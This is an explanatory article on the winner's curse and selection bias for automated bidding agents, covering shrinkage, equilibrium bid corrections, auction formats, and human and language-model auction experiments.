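Choosing the highest estimate with no penalty for noise fails when many options have exact estimates and a few have enormous errors. One of the noisy options almost always has the highest estimate, so the agent in effect picks one of them at random. It could have had nearly the best option by considering only the exact estimates. Subtracting a penalty of c times the noise fails when there is also a large group of slightly noisy options, some of them good. If c is small, the agent still picks a very noisy option. If c is large, it marks down the slightly noisy group so heavily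 that it misses the good ones. No single c avoids both problems, because the penalty grows in proportion to the noise, while an option with enormous noise should be ignored.

Their alternative is to discard the noisiest options and take the highest estimate among the rest. The right cutoff depends on how widely the true values vary. The agent doesn't know this, so it draws a random fraction between 0 and 1 and keeps that share of the options, starting with the least noisy. It needs to know only how the options rank by noise, not how noisy each one is.

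The guarantee is loose. If a fraction q of the options have small enough errors, an agent using the rule earns on average at least q²/20 of what someone who knew every true value would earn. With half the options accurate, that is one eightieth. The result is useful because this share doesn't shrink towards zero as the number of options grows, which can happen under the other two rules. These are worst cases, so they don't contradict the gains that Bax and colleagues found in ordinary auctions. An agent that can estimate a prior should use it, because picking the highest posterior mean is optimal when the distribution of true values is known, as Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also note. The posterior mean automatically discounts extremely noisy estimates, because w falls towards zero as σ grows.

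### Correcting only the forecast

If all estimates are equally noisy, the agent can keep its ranking and correct only the forecast for its pick. Sample splitting does this by choosing with one part of the data and valuing the choice with the rest. Suppose each machine's inspection consists of two independent halves, each with an error of about $1,414. If the agent chooses on the first half alone, the second half gives an unbiased estimate of its pick's value. But the machine it picks is worth about $11,448 on average, $325 less than if it had used both halves to choose.

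The agent can save money by choosing a machine with all the data and then inspecting only that machine again. The second estimate is unbiased if its errors are independent of those in the first. But if the agent goes ahead only when the second estimate is also high, it has selected on that estimate too and should shrink it.

Other methods avoid collecting new data:

- Cross-fitting splits the data, chooses on each half, values each choice on the other half and averages the two results. The halves may choose different options, in which case the average describes neither.
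- The bootstrap simulates many new datasets from the existing one, repeats the choice in each and subtracts the average overestimate it finds.
- Conditional inference asks what true value would make the winning estimate typical, given that it beat the runner-up.

Conditional inference becomes unstable when the top two estimates are close. If the winning estimate is $13,500 with an error of $1,000, and the runner-up's is $13,000, the method puts the winner's true value at about $12,400. If the runner-up's estimate is $13,400, that figure drops to about $6,700, because such a narrow win would be typical only if the winner's true value were very low. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) proposed a hybrid method that keeps the result within a range that would be plausible whichever option had won.

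*Valuing Winners* compared these methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and found that none was best in every case. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equal or close. When they were far apart, the uncorrected estimate did best, because there was little overestimate to remove and every correction added noise. The paper also reports simulations based on data from Optimizely, a platform for testing versions of a website. In that data, 82 percent of versions made no difference. Cross-fitting was least biased in these simulations when there were few versions, while shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew.

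For the choice itself, picking the highest raw estimate lost the least value in every setting where the choice mattered. This doesn't conflict with the results from Yahoo, because these experiments gave each treatment about the same number of people, so the estimates were about equally noisy. An agent whose estimates differ widely in quality should correct them before choosing.

### Policies learned from data

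Many agents learn a policy, a rule that maps the features of each listing or customer to a decision. Their errors often come from the model rather than from random noise, and splitting the data doesn't remove model errors.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives a simple example. An outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment until just before the maximum size, then drops to zero. A straight line fits almost all the data well, so an agent that relies on it chooses the maximum. If the peak is at 98 percent of the maximum size, the line predicts 99 percent of the best possible outcome, but the actual outcome is zero. A second line fitted to fresh data gives the same prediction. A bidding agent could make this mistake with a price model that is accurate for common machines but wrong for a few rare ones, because the agent will seek out the rare machines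 that the model overvalues.

The paper's survey of the journal *Management Science* suggests that the problem is common. Of 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 that learned a policy from data and reported its benefit, 53 used a model to predict what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. The paper also simulates the placement of refugees in 43 American locations, with employment chances set so that no placement policy could raise the overall employment rate. A method from earlier research on refugee placement still produced estimated gains of around 60 percent.

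The simulation shows that the method can report gains that don't exist, not that the real placement policies fail. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the American policy with methods that include inverse probability weighting, which uses the real outcomes of past cases where the logged decision matched the new policy's and gives more weight to decisions that were unlikely at the time. The estimated gains stayed similar in size and were statistically significant in most cases.

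Inverse probability weighting is unbiased if the probabilities are known and the test data played no part in choosing the policy, but it is very noisy when there are many possible decisions, because few past cases match the policy's choices. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) therefore chooses a policy by weighing its expected gain against the chance that a later test will find the gain statistically significant. The resulting policies stay closer to past decisions and often randomise. This caution is related to the lower confidence bounds that some learned policies use.

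One test of the new method used data from about 680,000 pharmacy patients who had received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. Choosing the message with the highest predicted effect for each patient was expected to increase the vaccination rate by 20 percent. On held-out patients, the estimated increase was 3.5 percent and not statistically significant. The new method's policy also achieved about 3.5 percent, but its result was significant. Its model still predicted far too large a gain, so the owner of an agent trained this way needs a separate forecast before setting a budget.

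## Setting a bid that allows for what winning reveals

Shrinkage can make an estimate right given what the agent knows when it bids, but the agent learns more about the item's value if it wins. Suppose the agent bids for one used machine against four dealers whose estimates are as noisy as its own. It estimates the machine at $11,000, shrinks that to $10,500 and bids $10,200, and the dealers follow the same rule. The agent wins only if all four dealers had lower estimates, and machines won that way are worth about $9,910 on average. The agent expected to make $300 but loses about $290 on average.

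The $10,500 average includes the machines on which a dealer outbids the agent, and those tend to be the better ones. The agent should base its bid on the average value of the machines it wins.

### The value of an item, given a win

The correction is easiest to derive when errors are spread evenly. If the item is worth v and the largest possible error is ε, each of the n bidders' estimates is equally likely to fall anywhere between v − ε and v + ε. On average, the estimates divide this range into n + 1 equal gaps of 2ε/(n + 1). The highest estimate is on average one gap below v + ε, so it exceeds v by ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

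If v could lie anywhere in a much wider range, with no value more likely than another, the estimate needs no shrinkage. The agent can then subtract the same amount from its own estimate x:

expected value if x is the highest estimate = x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Suppose the agent estimates an item at $100, errors can be as large as $12, and the agent is one of four bidders. The correction is 12 × 3/5 = $7.20, so the item is worth $92.80 on average if the agent has the highest estimate. With seven bidders, the correction is 12 × 6/8 = $9, and the item is worth $91 on average.

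A supplier in a procurement auction adds the correction to its cost estimate instead. If a good has both private and common value, the correction applies only to the common part.

### Keeping a margin

A bid of $92.80 would break even on average. To make a profit, the agent has to bid less, by an amount that depends on how its rivals bid. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, credit Wilson with working out the first equilibrium for first-price auctions of this kind in 1977. In an equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid. With evenly spread errors, every bidder's equilibrium bid is about x − ε, which is $88 in the example.

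Suppose the three rivals each bid $12 below their own estimates and the agent bids $88. The agent wins one auction in four, so raising its bid by $1 costs about $0.25 per auction in higher payments. The raise also wins about one more auction in every 24, which the agent would otherwise have narrowly lost to a rival. Items in those extra auctions are worth about $94, so each brings a profit of about $6, or about $0.25 when averaged over all auctions. The gain equals the cost, so the agent has no reason to change its bid.

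The agent therefore bids $12 below its estimate. Of that, $7.20 corrects the estimate and $4.80 is its expected profit when it wins. With seven bidders, the correction is $9 and the expected profit is $3. Kagel and Levin point out that x − ε is also the lowest value the item could have, so a bidder who follows this rule never loses money. The exact formula adds a small amount for estimates near the bottom of the range of possible values, but that amount quickly becomes negligible as estimates rise.

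### More rivals

With more rivals, winning is stronger evidence that the agent overestimated the item's value, so the agent needs a larger correction. More rivals also make winning harder, which gives the agent a reason to accept a thinner margin. If the errors are uniformly distributed, the two effects cancel, and the equilibrium bid stays at $88 regardless of the number of rivals.

With normal errors and the same wide range of possible values, adding bidders soon increases the correction for what winning reveals by more than it reduces the profit margin. The total reduction in the bid is about 1.51 standard deviations of the error with four bidders, 1.64 with seven and 1.76 with ten, so the agent should bid less as the number of bidders grows.

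An agent that leaves out the correction does the opposite. Many bidding programs choose the bid b that maximises

(value estimate − b) × chance of winning at b

This calculation is right for a private value, but for a common value it counts every win as worth the full $100. If every bidder calculates this way, each bids 2ε/n below its own estimate, so bids rise as rivals join.

| Bidders | Value given a win | Equilibrium bid | Profit per win | Bid without the correction | Profit per win |
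|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $94.00 | $88 | $6.00 | $92.00 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $92.80 | $88 | $4.80 | $94.00 | −$1.20 |
| 7 | $91.00 | $88 | $3.00 | $96.57 | −$5.57 |
| 10 | $90.18 | $88 | $2.18 | $97.60 | −$7.42 |

A more accurate forecast of the chance of winning doesn't fix the problem, because the mistake is in the estimate of the item's value. An agent tested against only two rivals would also appear profitable.

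### Second-price and ascending auctions

In a second-price auction for an item with a private value, an agent can safely bid what the item is worth to it, because its own bid never sets the price it pays. This is not safe when the item has a common value. If all four bidders in the example bid their own estimates, the winner pays the second-highest estimate, which on average is $2.40 more than the item is worth, and with seven bidders the average loss is $6.

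Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, extended Wilson's analysis to other auction formats. In their second-price equilibrium, each bidder bids the item's expected value, assuming that its own estimate is the highest and that the best rival's estimate equals it. Bidders assume a tie because a slightly higher bid changes the result only when they are nearly tied with a rival. If errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, a bidder with estimate x in an auction with n bidders should bid x − ε(n − 2)/n. With an estimate of $100 and errors of up to $12, that is $94 with four bidders and about $91.43 with seven.

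In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, and the agent can learn from the prices at which rivals drop out. Suppose bidders can't return after leaving and their estimation errors are evenly spread. The bidder with the lowest estimate then leaves when the price reaches that estimate. If that happens at $84 and the agent's own estimate is $100, the agent should stay in until the price reaches the midpoint, $92. If the first exit comes at $96, it should stay in until $98.

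The midpoint is the right limit because the value can be at most ε above the lowest estimate and at most ε below the highest, and every value in that range is equally likely. Later exits add no information in this case, but every exit would if the errors were normally distributed.

The winner's average profit depends on the format:

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Ascending |
|---|---|---|---|
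| 4 | $4.80 | $3.60 | $2.40 |
| 7 | $3.00 | $2.57 | $1.50 |

Milgrom and Weber proved that, in a wide range of cases, ascending auctions bring sellers higher average prices than second-price auctions. An agent that switches auction formats therefore needs a new bidding rule and a new profit forecast.

These rankings assume that bidders make the right correction, and some formats make the need for it easier to see. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a stronger winner's curse in first-price than in second-price auctions for all five language models they tested. A descending auction, where the first person to stop a falling price wins, calls for the same bids as a first-price auction. But in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) found that people overbid less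 when they could see that nobody had yet stopped the price.

Levin and colleagues also distinguish between failing to ask what a win would reveal and asking but getting the answer wrong. In their auctions, which had six bidders whose estimates could be off by up to 24, the correction is about 17. They expected even people who asked the right question to underestimate this correction. An auditor can check an agent for each fault separately.

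### Cursed bidding

Eyster and Rabin measure how far a bidder neglects the correction with a number χ between 0 and 1. A bidder with χ = 0 makes the full correction, and one with χ = 1, called fully cursed, makes none. In between, the bidder acts as if the item were worth

(1 − χ) × its actual value + χ × the value expected from the bidder's own estimate alone

In a cursed equilibrium, every bidder makes this mistake but correctly predicts its rivals' bids and otherwise responds to them as well as possible. In the first-price example, the equilibrium bid is x − ε + χε(n − 2)/n.

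With χ at one half, the agent bids $91 against three rivals and makes $1.80 per win. Against six rivals, the same degree of neglect leads it to bid about $92.29 and lose $1.29 per win. Eyster and Rabin estimated χ from laboratory auctions of different sizes. Their averages for four, five, six and seven bidders all lie between 0.41 and 0.64 and show no clear trend, so profits can disappear as the number of bidders grows even if bidders become no more careless.

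Cursed equilibrium assumes that a bidder predicts rivals' bids correctly. This is awkward because predicting them correctly takes experience, and an experienced bidder should have noticed the losses. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) drops this assumption. It allows a bidder to hold any belief about how rivals bid, as long as those bids would make sense for rivals who make the same mistake. The method starts with every possible bid and repeatedly deletes those that no such belief could justify. The remaining bids are cursed-rationalizable.

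Cohen and Li proved that this gives the same result as ordinary strategic reasoning about a different game, in which each bidder's value depends only on its own information. A cursed bidder can predict its rivals flawlessly but still reasons from the wrong payoffs. Thinking more steps ahead doesn't help, because every step uses those payoffs.

### Avery and Kagel's two-bidder auction

*Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs* (Avery and Kagel, 1997) shows the mistake with a simple example. Two bidders compete in a second-price auction for an item worth x + y to both of them. One bidder sees x and the other sees y, and each number is drawn uniformly between $1 and $4.

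The equilibrium bid is 2x. If x is larger than y, the first bidder wins, pays 2y and receives x + y, which is more than 2y. The loser would have had to pay 2x to win, which is more than the item is worth, so neither bidder could have done better with a different bid.

A bidder who ignores what winning reveals adds the average of the other number, 2.5, to its own number x and bids x + 2.5. If both bidders do this, the winner pays y + 2.5 for an item worth x + y, so its profit is x − 2.5. It loses money whenever it wins with a number below 2.5. When its number is above 2.5, it profits from winning but bids less than in equilibrium, so cursed bidders don't always bid too high.

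Inexperienced people's bids averaged 1.13x + 2.64, which Avery and Kagel could not distinguish statistically from x + 2.5. Experienced people bid 1.34x + 1.99, somewhat closer to 2x. When experienced people won with an x of 2.5 or less, they still lost money 65 percent of the time.

Cohen and Li's method predicts a bid of x + 2.5 without assuming anything about experience. A cursed bidder treats x + 2.5 as a private value, and in a second-price auction, bidding a private value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rival does. The prediction requires only that the bidder thinks every rival bid is possible. Under the same assumption, ordinary strategic reasoning allows any bid from x + 1 to x + 4.

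The design also rules out some other explanations. Bidders can't be overconfident about their own information, because each knows half of the value exactly. Risk aversion doesn't change the equilibrium, because the winner never loses money in it. Eyster and Rabin concede that a tendency to bid near the middle of the range could produce a similar pattern here, though it wouldn't explain overbidding in most other experiments.

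The best bid also depends on the rival's skill. Against a rival who always bids y + 2.5, the agent makes x − 2.5 on every win, whatever y is. It should therefore outbid that rival whenever x is above 2.5 and stay out when x is below 2.5. Neither a bid of 2x nor a bid of x + 2.5 follows this rule.

In another version, both bidders knew that one of them would receive an extra $1 for winning. The advantaged bidder always wins in equilibrium, because if the two were about to tie, either the price would be worth paying for the other bidder, and the advantaged bidder would gain by bidding more, or it would not, and the other bidder should bid less. In practice, advantaged bidders won only 62 percent of auctions among inexperienced people and 71 percent among experienced ones, and their rivals lost money on average by bidding too much. An agent that faces a rival with a known advantage should therefore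 reduce its bid by more than usual.

### When the number of rivals is unknown

An agent often has to bid without knowing how many rivals it has. Suppose the auction in the $100 example is equally likely to have four or seven bidders. The agent wins a quarter of the smaller auctions and a seventh of the larger ones, so about 64 percent of its wins come from the smaller ones. Given a win, the item is worth about $92.15, slightly more than the $91.90 from a simple average of the two cases.

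*Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) studies first-price auctions in which the number of bidders varies at random. Winning with a very high bid reveals little about the item, because such a bid beats almost anyone. Winning with a very low bid also reveals little, because it happens mostly when there are no rivals. The correction for what winning reveals is therefore largest for bids in the middle.

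Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth $12,000 or $8,000, and the agent faces five rivals on average. With a middling bid, its chance of beating any given rival is 30 percent if the machine is good and 70 percent if it is bad. If the number of rivals follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random arrivals, the agent wins 3 percent of the time when the machine is good and 22 percent when it is bad. Winning therefore lowers the machine's expected value from $10,000 to about $8,480, before allowing for the agent's own estimate. With a bid at either extreme, the expected value stays at $10,000.

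If the agent knows how many rivals it has, winning with a lower bid is always a worse sign about the item's value. This may not hold when the number of rivals is hidden, so a rule learned from auctions with a known number of bidders can be wrong there. Lauermann and Speit mention that eBay shows how many people have bid but not how many are waiting to bid in the last seconds.

### What to estimate, and which errors cost most

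An agent can calculate the correction from its past auctions. For each one, it should record its estimate, its bid, the number of rivals (or its best guess), the price, and the item's realised value, meaning what it later proved to be worth. The correction is the average of estimate minus realised value across auctions the agent won against a similar number of rivals. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a chapter from an economics textbook, notes that oil companies can use their own past errors this way, and that the correction grows slowly beyond a dozen or so bidders. The agent can therefore group large auctions together but should separate small ones by number of bidders.

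The correction also depends on the agent's own bidding. If the agent cuts its bid from $88 to $84 in the four-bidder example while its rivals bid as before, it wins only when its estimate exceeds theirs by a larger margin, so its average overestimate when it wins rises from $7.20 to $8. The agent should measure the correction again after any change to its bidding rule.

In second-price auctions, recording the highest rival bid is also useful. The agent can then estimate the average value of items for each combination of its own estimate and that bid. It should look for the bid that equals this average value. Eyster and Rabin used a version of this method to find the best replies to the people in Avery and Kagel's experiment. Avery and Kagel instead replayed each bid against all the other recorded bids and compared the average payoffs, which an agent's owner can also do. By their measure,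 mistaken bids cost inexperienced people about 12 cents per auction and experienced people about 7 cents, when the equilibrium profit was 50 cents.

Misjudging the noise can be expensive. An agent with an estimate of $100 will bid $92 instead of $88 if it believes errors are at most $8 when they can be as large as $12. The table shows the agent's average profit at that estimate per auction entered, including those it loses, when its rivals bid $12 below their own estimates.

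| Agent's bid | Four bidders | Seven bidders |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0.55 | $0.08 |
| $84 | $0.96 | $0.26 |
| $88 | $1.20 | $0.43 |
| $92 | $0.86 | $0.10 |
| $96 | −$0.19 | −$0.91 |

Bidding too high costs more than bidding too low by the same amount, and the difference grows with the number of rivals. An agent unsure of the noise should therefore lean towards a larger estimate of it. Misjudging the number of rivals matters less here, because the equilibrium bid is $88 in both columns. It matters more when errors are normally distributed, and Kagel and Levin mention such misjudgement as a possible reason why oil companies lost money on leases that drew unusually many bids.

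The agent should not raise its bid to match overconfident rivals. If the three rivals make no correction and bid only $6 below their estimates, the agent's best bid is still $88. It then wins about 8 percent of auctions and earns $0.28 per auction entered. If it followed the rivals' rule instead, it would lose $0.30 per auction. Against six such rivals, the best bid wins fewer than one auction in a hundred and earns about a cent per auction, so the agent should skip the auction if inspecting the item costs more than that.

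## How human and AI bidders have fared

People who bid on items of uncertain common value usually allow for the likelihood that the winner has overestimated the item's value, but they don't adjust enough, and they lose money when they face many rivals. Language models have made the same mistake in similar auctions, though most of the models tested are now old. The human evidence comes from auctions of offshore oil leases, where firms risked large sums but kept their estimates secret, and from laboratory experiments, where the experimenters knew every estimate and value.

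### Offshore oil leases

According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Atlantic Richfield once won every lease it bid on at a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell had to prevent a repeat. They simulated lease sales on a computer, assuming that bids follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. As proof of their assumptions, Capen said the company could predict reasonably well how many leases it would win and how much it would spend. That is good evidence that they understood their rivals' bids, but it doesn't show that the leases were worth the price.

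Kagel and Levin write in *Winner's Curse* that economists doubted claims like the engineers' that returns were low "year after year", because such claims imply that firms kept repeating an expensive mistake. Low returns can have other causes, such as a fall in the oil price after the sale. Even firms that bid correctly earn little against many rivals. In the $100 example, the profit per win falls from $4.80 with four bidders to $2.18 with ten. Kagel and Levin conclude that unreliable data and other possible explanations make it very hard to prove a winner's curse from field data.

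How firms respond to competition is more informative than their profits. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* compares two offshore regions. Where the value of tracts was very uncertain, individual firms bid lower on tracts that attracted more bidders, other things being equal. This pattern did not appear in a sale where firms had bid before and already owned closely related tracts. Both results are consistent with firms correcting for the winner's curse, because a firm with better estimates needs a smaller correction.

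Earlier studies missed this pattern because they used only the bids that firms submitted. A firm that expects fierce competition and stays away leaves no bid in the data, so the remaining bids make the industry look bolder than it was. An agent's log has the same gap if it omits the auctions the agent declined to enter.

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, had better data. They studied federal leases sold from 1954 to 1970 in areas where nobody had drilled, and compared the bids with what the tracts later proved to be worth. The bids fitted a common-value model better than a private-value one. They concluded that firms were aware of the winner's curse and bid largely as equilibrium theory predicts. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, which studies firms that bid jointly for such leases,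 also finds the bids consistent with common values and shows that fear of the curse can keep firms from bidding at all.

These leases date from the same period as the engineers' complaint, so early overbidding followed by learning can't explain the disagreement. More plausibly, the industry bid sensibly on average while some firms, or the bidders in some sales, overbid badly. The dispute is also partly about what "winner's curse" means. Kagel and Levin complain that many theorists use the term for the gap between a winner's estimate and the item's expected value, even when the bidder fully allows for that gap and makes a profit.

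### Coin jars and laboratory auctions

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran 48 sealed-bid auctions with business students. The prizes were jars of coins or small objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the typical winner lost about $2. Winners overpaid even though the average estimate was far too low, because the winning bid came from someone whose guess was well above the rest. Thaler recommends the jar as a classroom demonstration and expects the average bid to be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

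The coin-jar auctions did not control how accurate the students' guesses were. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) did this by giving each bidder a private estimate with a known range of error. Their bidders had already taken part in such auctions. Groups of three or four bid about as equilibrium theory predicts, but groups of six or seven bid more aggressively and lost money. The bidders in these larger groups responded to the extra competition, as they should in a private-value auction, but did not account for the greater chance that a winner who beats more rivals has overestimated the item's value.

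Shah and colleagues cite this experiment as showing average losses of about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. The four-bidder loss is hard to reconcile with Kagel and Levin's own finding for small groups, since winners make a profit in equilibrium. The only finding common to both accounts is that results get worse in larger groups.

Inexperienced bidders do worse than experienced ones. *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel, Levin and colleagues, 1989) reported that winners consistently lost money in the early rounds. Profits later turned positive but stayed far below the equilibrium level, and a sizable minority of bids still exceeded the item's expected value given that the bidder's estimate was the highest. Profits improved partly because bidders gained experience and partly because the worst bidders went bankrupt. Someone who runs many agents and shuts down the ones that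 lose money would also see average profit rise, even if no agent had learned anything.

The possibility of bankruptcy also suggests a different explanation for the losses. A bidder with only a few dollars left in the experiment can't lose more than that, so a reckless bid risks little and might pay off. Lind and Plott (1991), in *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers*, repeated the auctions under conditions that made bankruptcy unlikely, and winners still lost money, so limited losses can't be the whole explanation.

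Experience helps mainly in the kind of auction where people gained it. Kagel and Levin report that people who had learned to avoid the winner's curse against three rivals fell for it again against six. Bidders also did better in ascending auctions, where they could watch others drop out, but that experience didn't help them in sealed-bid auctions. Telling people that one rival knew the item's true value made no difference. Experienced industry executives did no better than students in the laboratory, which is one reason Kagel and Levin believe the curse also occurs in real markets.

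When Kagel and Levin gave all bidders the same extra evidence about the item's value, sellers earned more from experienced bidders, as theory predicts, because bidders who are less afraid of overpaying can bid closer to the expected value. But sellers earned less from inexperienced bidders, because the evidence showed some of them that their estimates were too high.

### Uncertain probabilities instead of uncertain values

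Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, found evidence that failing to consider what winning would reveal can't fully explain why people overbid. In their main experiment, 107 students bid in groups of four for lottery tickets that paid either a prize or nothing. Some students knew the chance of winning the prize and had a private estimate of its size. The others knew the size of the prize and had a private estimate of the chance.

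The two versions are equivalent. Suppose the known number is 60 and the student's estimate of the unknown number is 50. The ticket is worth 30 credits on average, whether it offers a 60 percent chance of about 50 credits or about a 50 percent chance of 60 credits. If estimates can be off by up to 8, a bid of about 27.1 credits breaks even, and the equilibrium bid is about 25.2. A student who ignored the fact that winning suggests an overestimate would value the ticket at 30 in both versions.

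When the size of the prize was uncertain, the students bid about 14 credits more than they estimated the ticket was worth. When the chance of getting the prize was uncertain, they bid about 4 credits less than their estimate, slightly below the equilibrium bid. Ngangoué and Schotter excluded 16 students who often made bids that could never pay off, but the difference remained when they included those students.

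Three further experiments looked for the cause:

- When 104 students priced the same tickets on their own, with no rivals, the gap between the two versions shrank from about 17 credits to about 4.
- Another 96 students estimated what tickets were worth after they had taken part in 40 auctions. Those with uncertain prizes now overestimated the tickets' value.
- In a final group of 53, students with uncertain prizes expected their rivals to overbid, which discouraged them from lowering their own bids. Help with valuing the ticket reduced their overbidding.

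Competition therefore seems to distort the bidder's estimate of an item's value, before the bidder decides how far below it to bid. A language model might have the same weakness, because it often values an item and chooses a bid in a single answer. Its owner can check by asking only for the item's value, asking for it again as part of an auction, and comparing the two estimates.

Winners still lost money in both versions, an average of 24 credits when the prize was uncertain and 10 when the chance was uncertain. Bids in the second version were close to equilibrium on average, but they varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the students' estimates, and the highest of four such bids is often too high. Winning in that version raised the probability that a student had the highest estimate only from 24 to 28 percent, compared with a rise from 19 to 36 percent when the prize was uncertain. An agent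 whose bids vary from run to run has the same problem, because it wins most often on the runs where it happens to bid too much.

### Language models in the same auctions

Shah and colleagues ran five language models through seven auction formats and compared the outcomes with published human results. The bidders in each auction were all copies of the same model, and each copy was told to maximise its expected profit and had one chance to bid. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small open model Llama-3-8B, and GPT-5-mini, the only one trained to reason at length before answering.

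The main measure is the average distance between a bid and the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. Bids that are too high or too low count equally. The table covers the four formats that separate private from common values.

| Bidder | Private value, first-price | Private value, second-price | Common value, first-price | Common value, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
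| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 32.3% |

GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value for the item, but made large errors when the item had the same uncertain value for every bidder. A model's performance on a private-value test is therefore weak evidence of whether it will avoid the winner's curse.

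People and models can have similar error totals but err in opposite directions. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92 percent of people's wrong bids were too high, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's were too low. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using models to predict which auction formats people will find harder, but not the size or direction of people's errors.

For GPT-4o, the paper also reports what winners earned in common-value auctions of different sizes.

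| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners in profit | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

AI bidders, like people, lose more when there are more bidders. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o made a profit against three rivals but lost money against five.

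These losses may come mainly from trusting very noisy estimates too much, rather than from neglecting what winning reveals. In the paper's standard common-value auction, each estimate can be off by up to $20, while the item is worth between $20 and $29, so a bid of $20 or less can never lose money. If the larger auctions used the same numbers, copies that bid their raw estimates would have lost $12 on average with four bidders and $15 with seven, so GPT-4o clearly bid below its estimates. But a bidder that combined its estimate with the known range of values, and ignored only what winning reveals, would have lost less than $1 on average. If the prompts stated that range, shrinkage would have prevented most of GPT-4o's loss.

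The common-value percentages need more caution than the profits. Shah and colleagues scale them differently from the private-value ones, and the human figures come from reported profits instead of individual bids. Their formula for the correct first-price bid assumes that values vary much more widely than errors, but in the models' auctions the errors were larger. If they used that formula to score the models, part of GPT-5-mini's 30.2 percent may come from the formula instead of the model's bidding. Every model except GPT-4o had only about 30 observations in each common-value format.

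None of the models had a calculator or could run code. A model with such tools could simulate the auction before bidding, provided it recognised that winning carries information about the item's value. More than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o cost under $400, so an agent's owner can afford to run the same test on the agent with its usual tools and instructions.

### Feedback, and bidding against language models

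GPT-4o did not learn from experience in Shah and colleagues' repeated auctions. It had access to its past bids and results over 15 rounds with private values, but its average error in first-price auctions was 25.2 percent in both the first five rounds and the last five.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, reports a more encouraging result for common-value auctions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek models bid against programs that simulated human bidders or played the equilibrium strategy. The models shaded their bids somewhat, but they still bid too aggressively when their estimates were high and suffered from the winner's curse. When their estimates were low, they barely accounted for the chance that the item was worth more than they thought. Feedback on past results reduced the curse.

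These findings may be compatible. In a common-value auction, a bidder can see that it paid more than the item was worth. In a private-value auction, a bidder who shades its bid too little still makes a profit, so it gets a much weaker signal of its mistake. The two studies also used different model versions.

The ICLR paper also found that the equilibrium bid may no longer be the best reply when language models bid aggressively, and that larger auctions and more uncertain values make it even less reliable. Theory would suggest this, because an equilibrium bid is the best reply only to rivals who also play the equilibrium. Avery and Kagel's two-bidder auction is a simple example. The ICLR experiments involved no people, so they don't show how human bidders would adapt to language models or how the models would respond in turn.

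### Losing money after working out the right bid

Language models lose some money for reasons other than misjudging an item's value. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* isolates these losses by giving six small open models an item's private value and the estimated chance of winning at each of five or seven possible bids. Finding the right answer takes only multiplication, and the winner's curse can't arise.

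Making each model reason for exactly 768 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, closed between 42 and 85 percent of the gap on the eBay data between the model's answer without reasoning and a calculator's answer. Most of the remaining loss arose after the model had written down the value of the best bid. For five of the six models, arithmetic errors explained at most 5 percent of the remaining loss.

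For DeepSeek-8B and the three Qwen models, the length limit caused much of the poor performance. In one case, a Qwen model had ranked the best bid first, but it ran out of space while working on the last option and answered with the highest bid on the menu. Without the limit, it finished the list and chose correctly. When five models could reason for up to 4,096 tokens and stop on their own, they closed 91 to 100 percent of the gap. The extra reasoning cost about a cent or less per decision, while the smallest profit at stake was $1.75.

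Phi-4-mini lost money mainly because of how the researchers collected its answer. They asked for its choice while its reasoning section was still open, and the letter it gave often differed from the option it had just named as best. Closing the section first raised its recovery from 42 to 84 percent. Granite-8B made arithmetic errors, but more often it ranked the best bid first and then didn't choose it.

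When DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models chose wrongly, they picked the highest bid in 40 to 48 percent of cases, compared with about 18 percent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. The researchers shuffled the options, so the position of the bids doesn't explain this. In a first-price auction, such a mistake raises the chance of winning but lowers the profit from a win, and it would add to any loss from the winner's curse.

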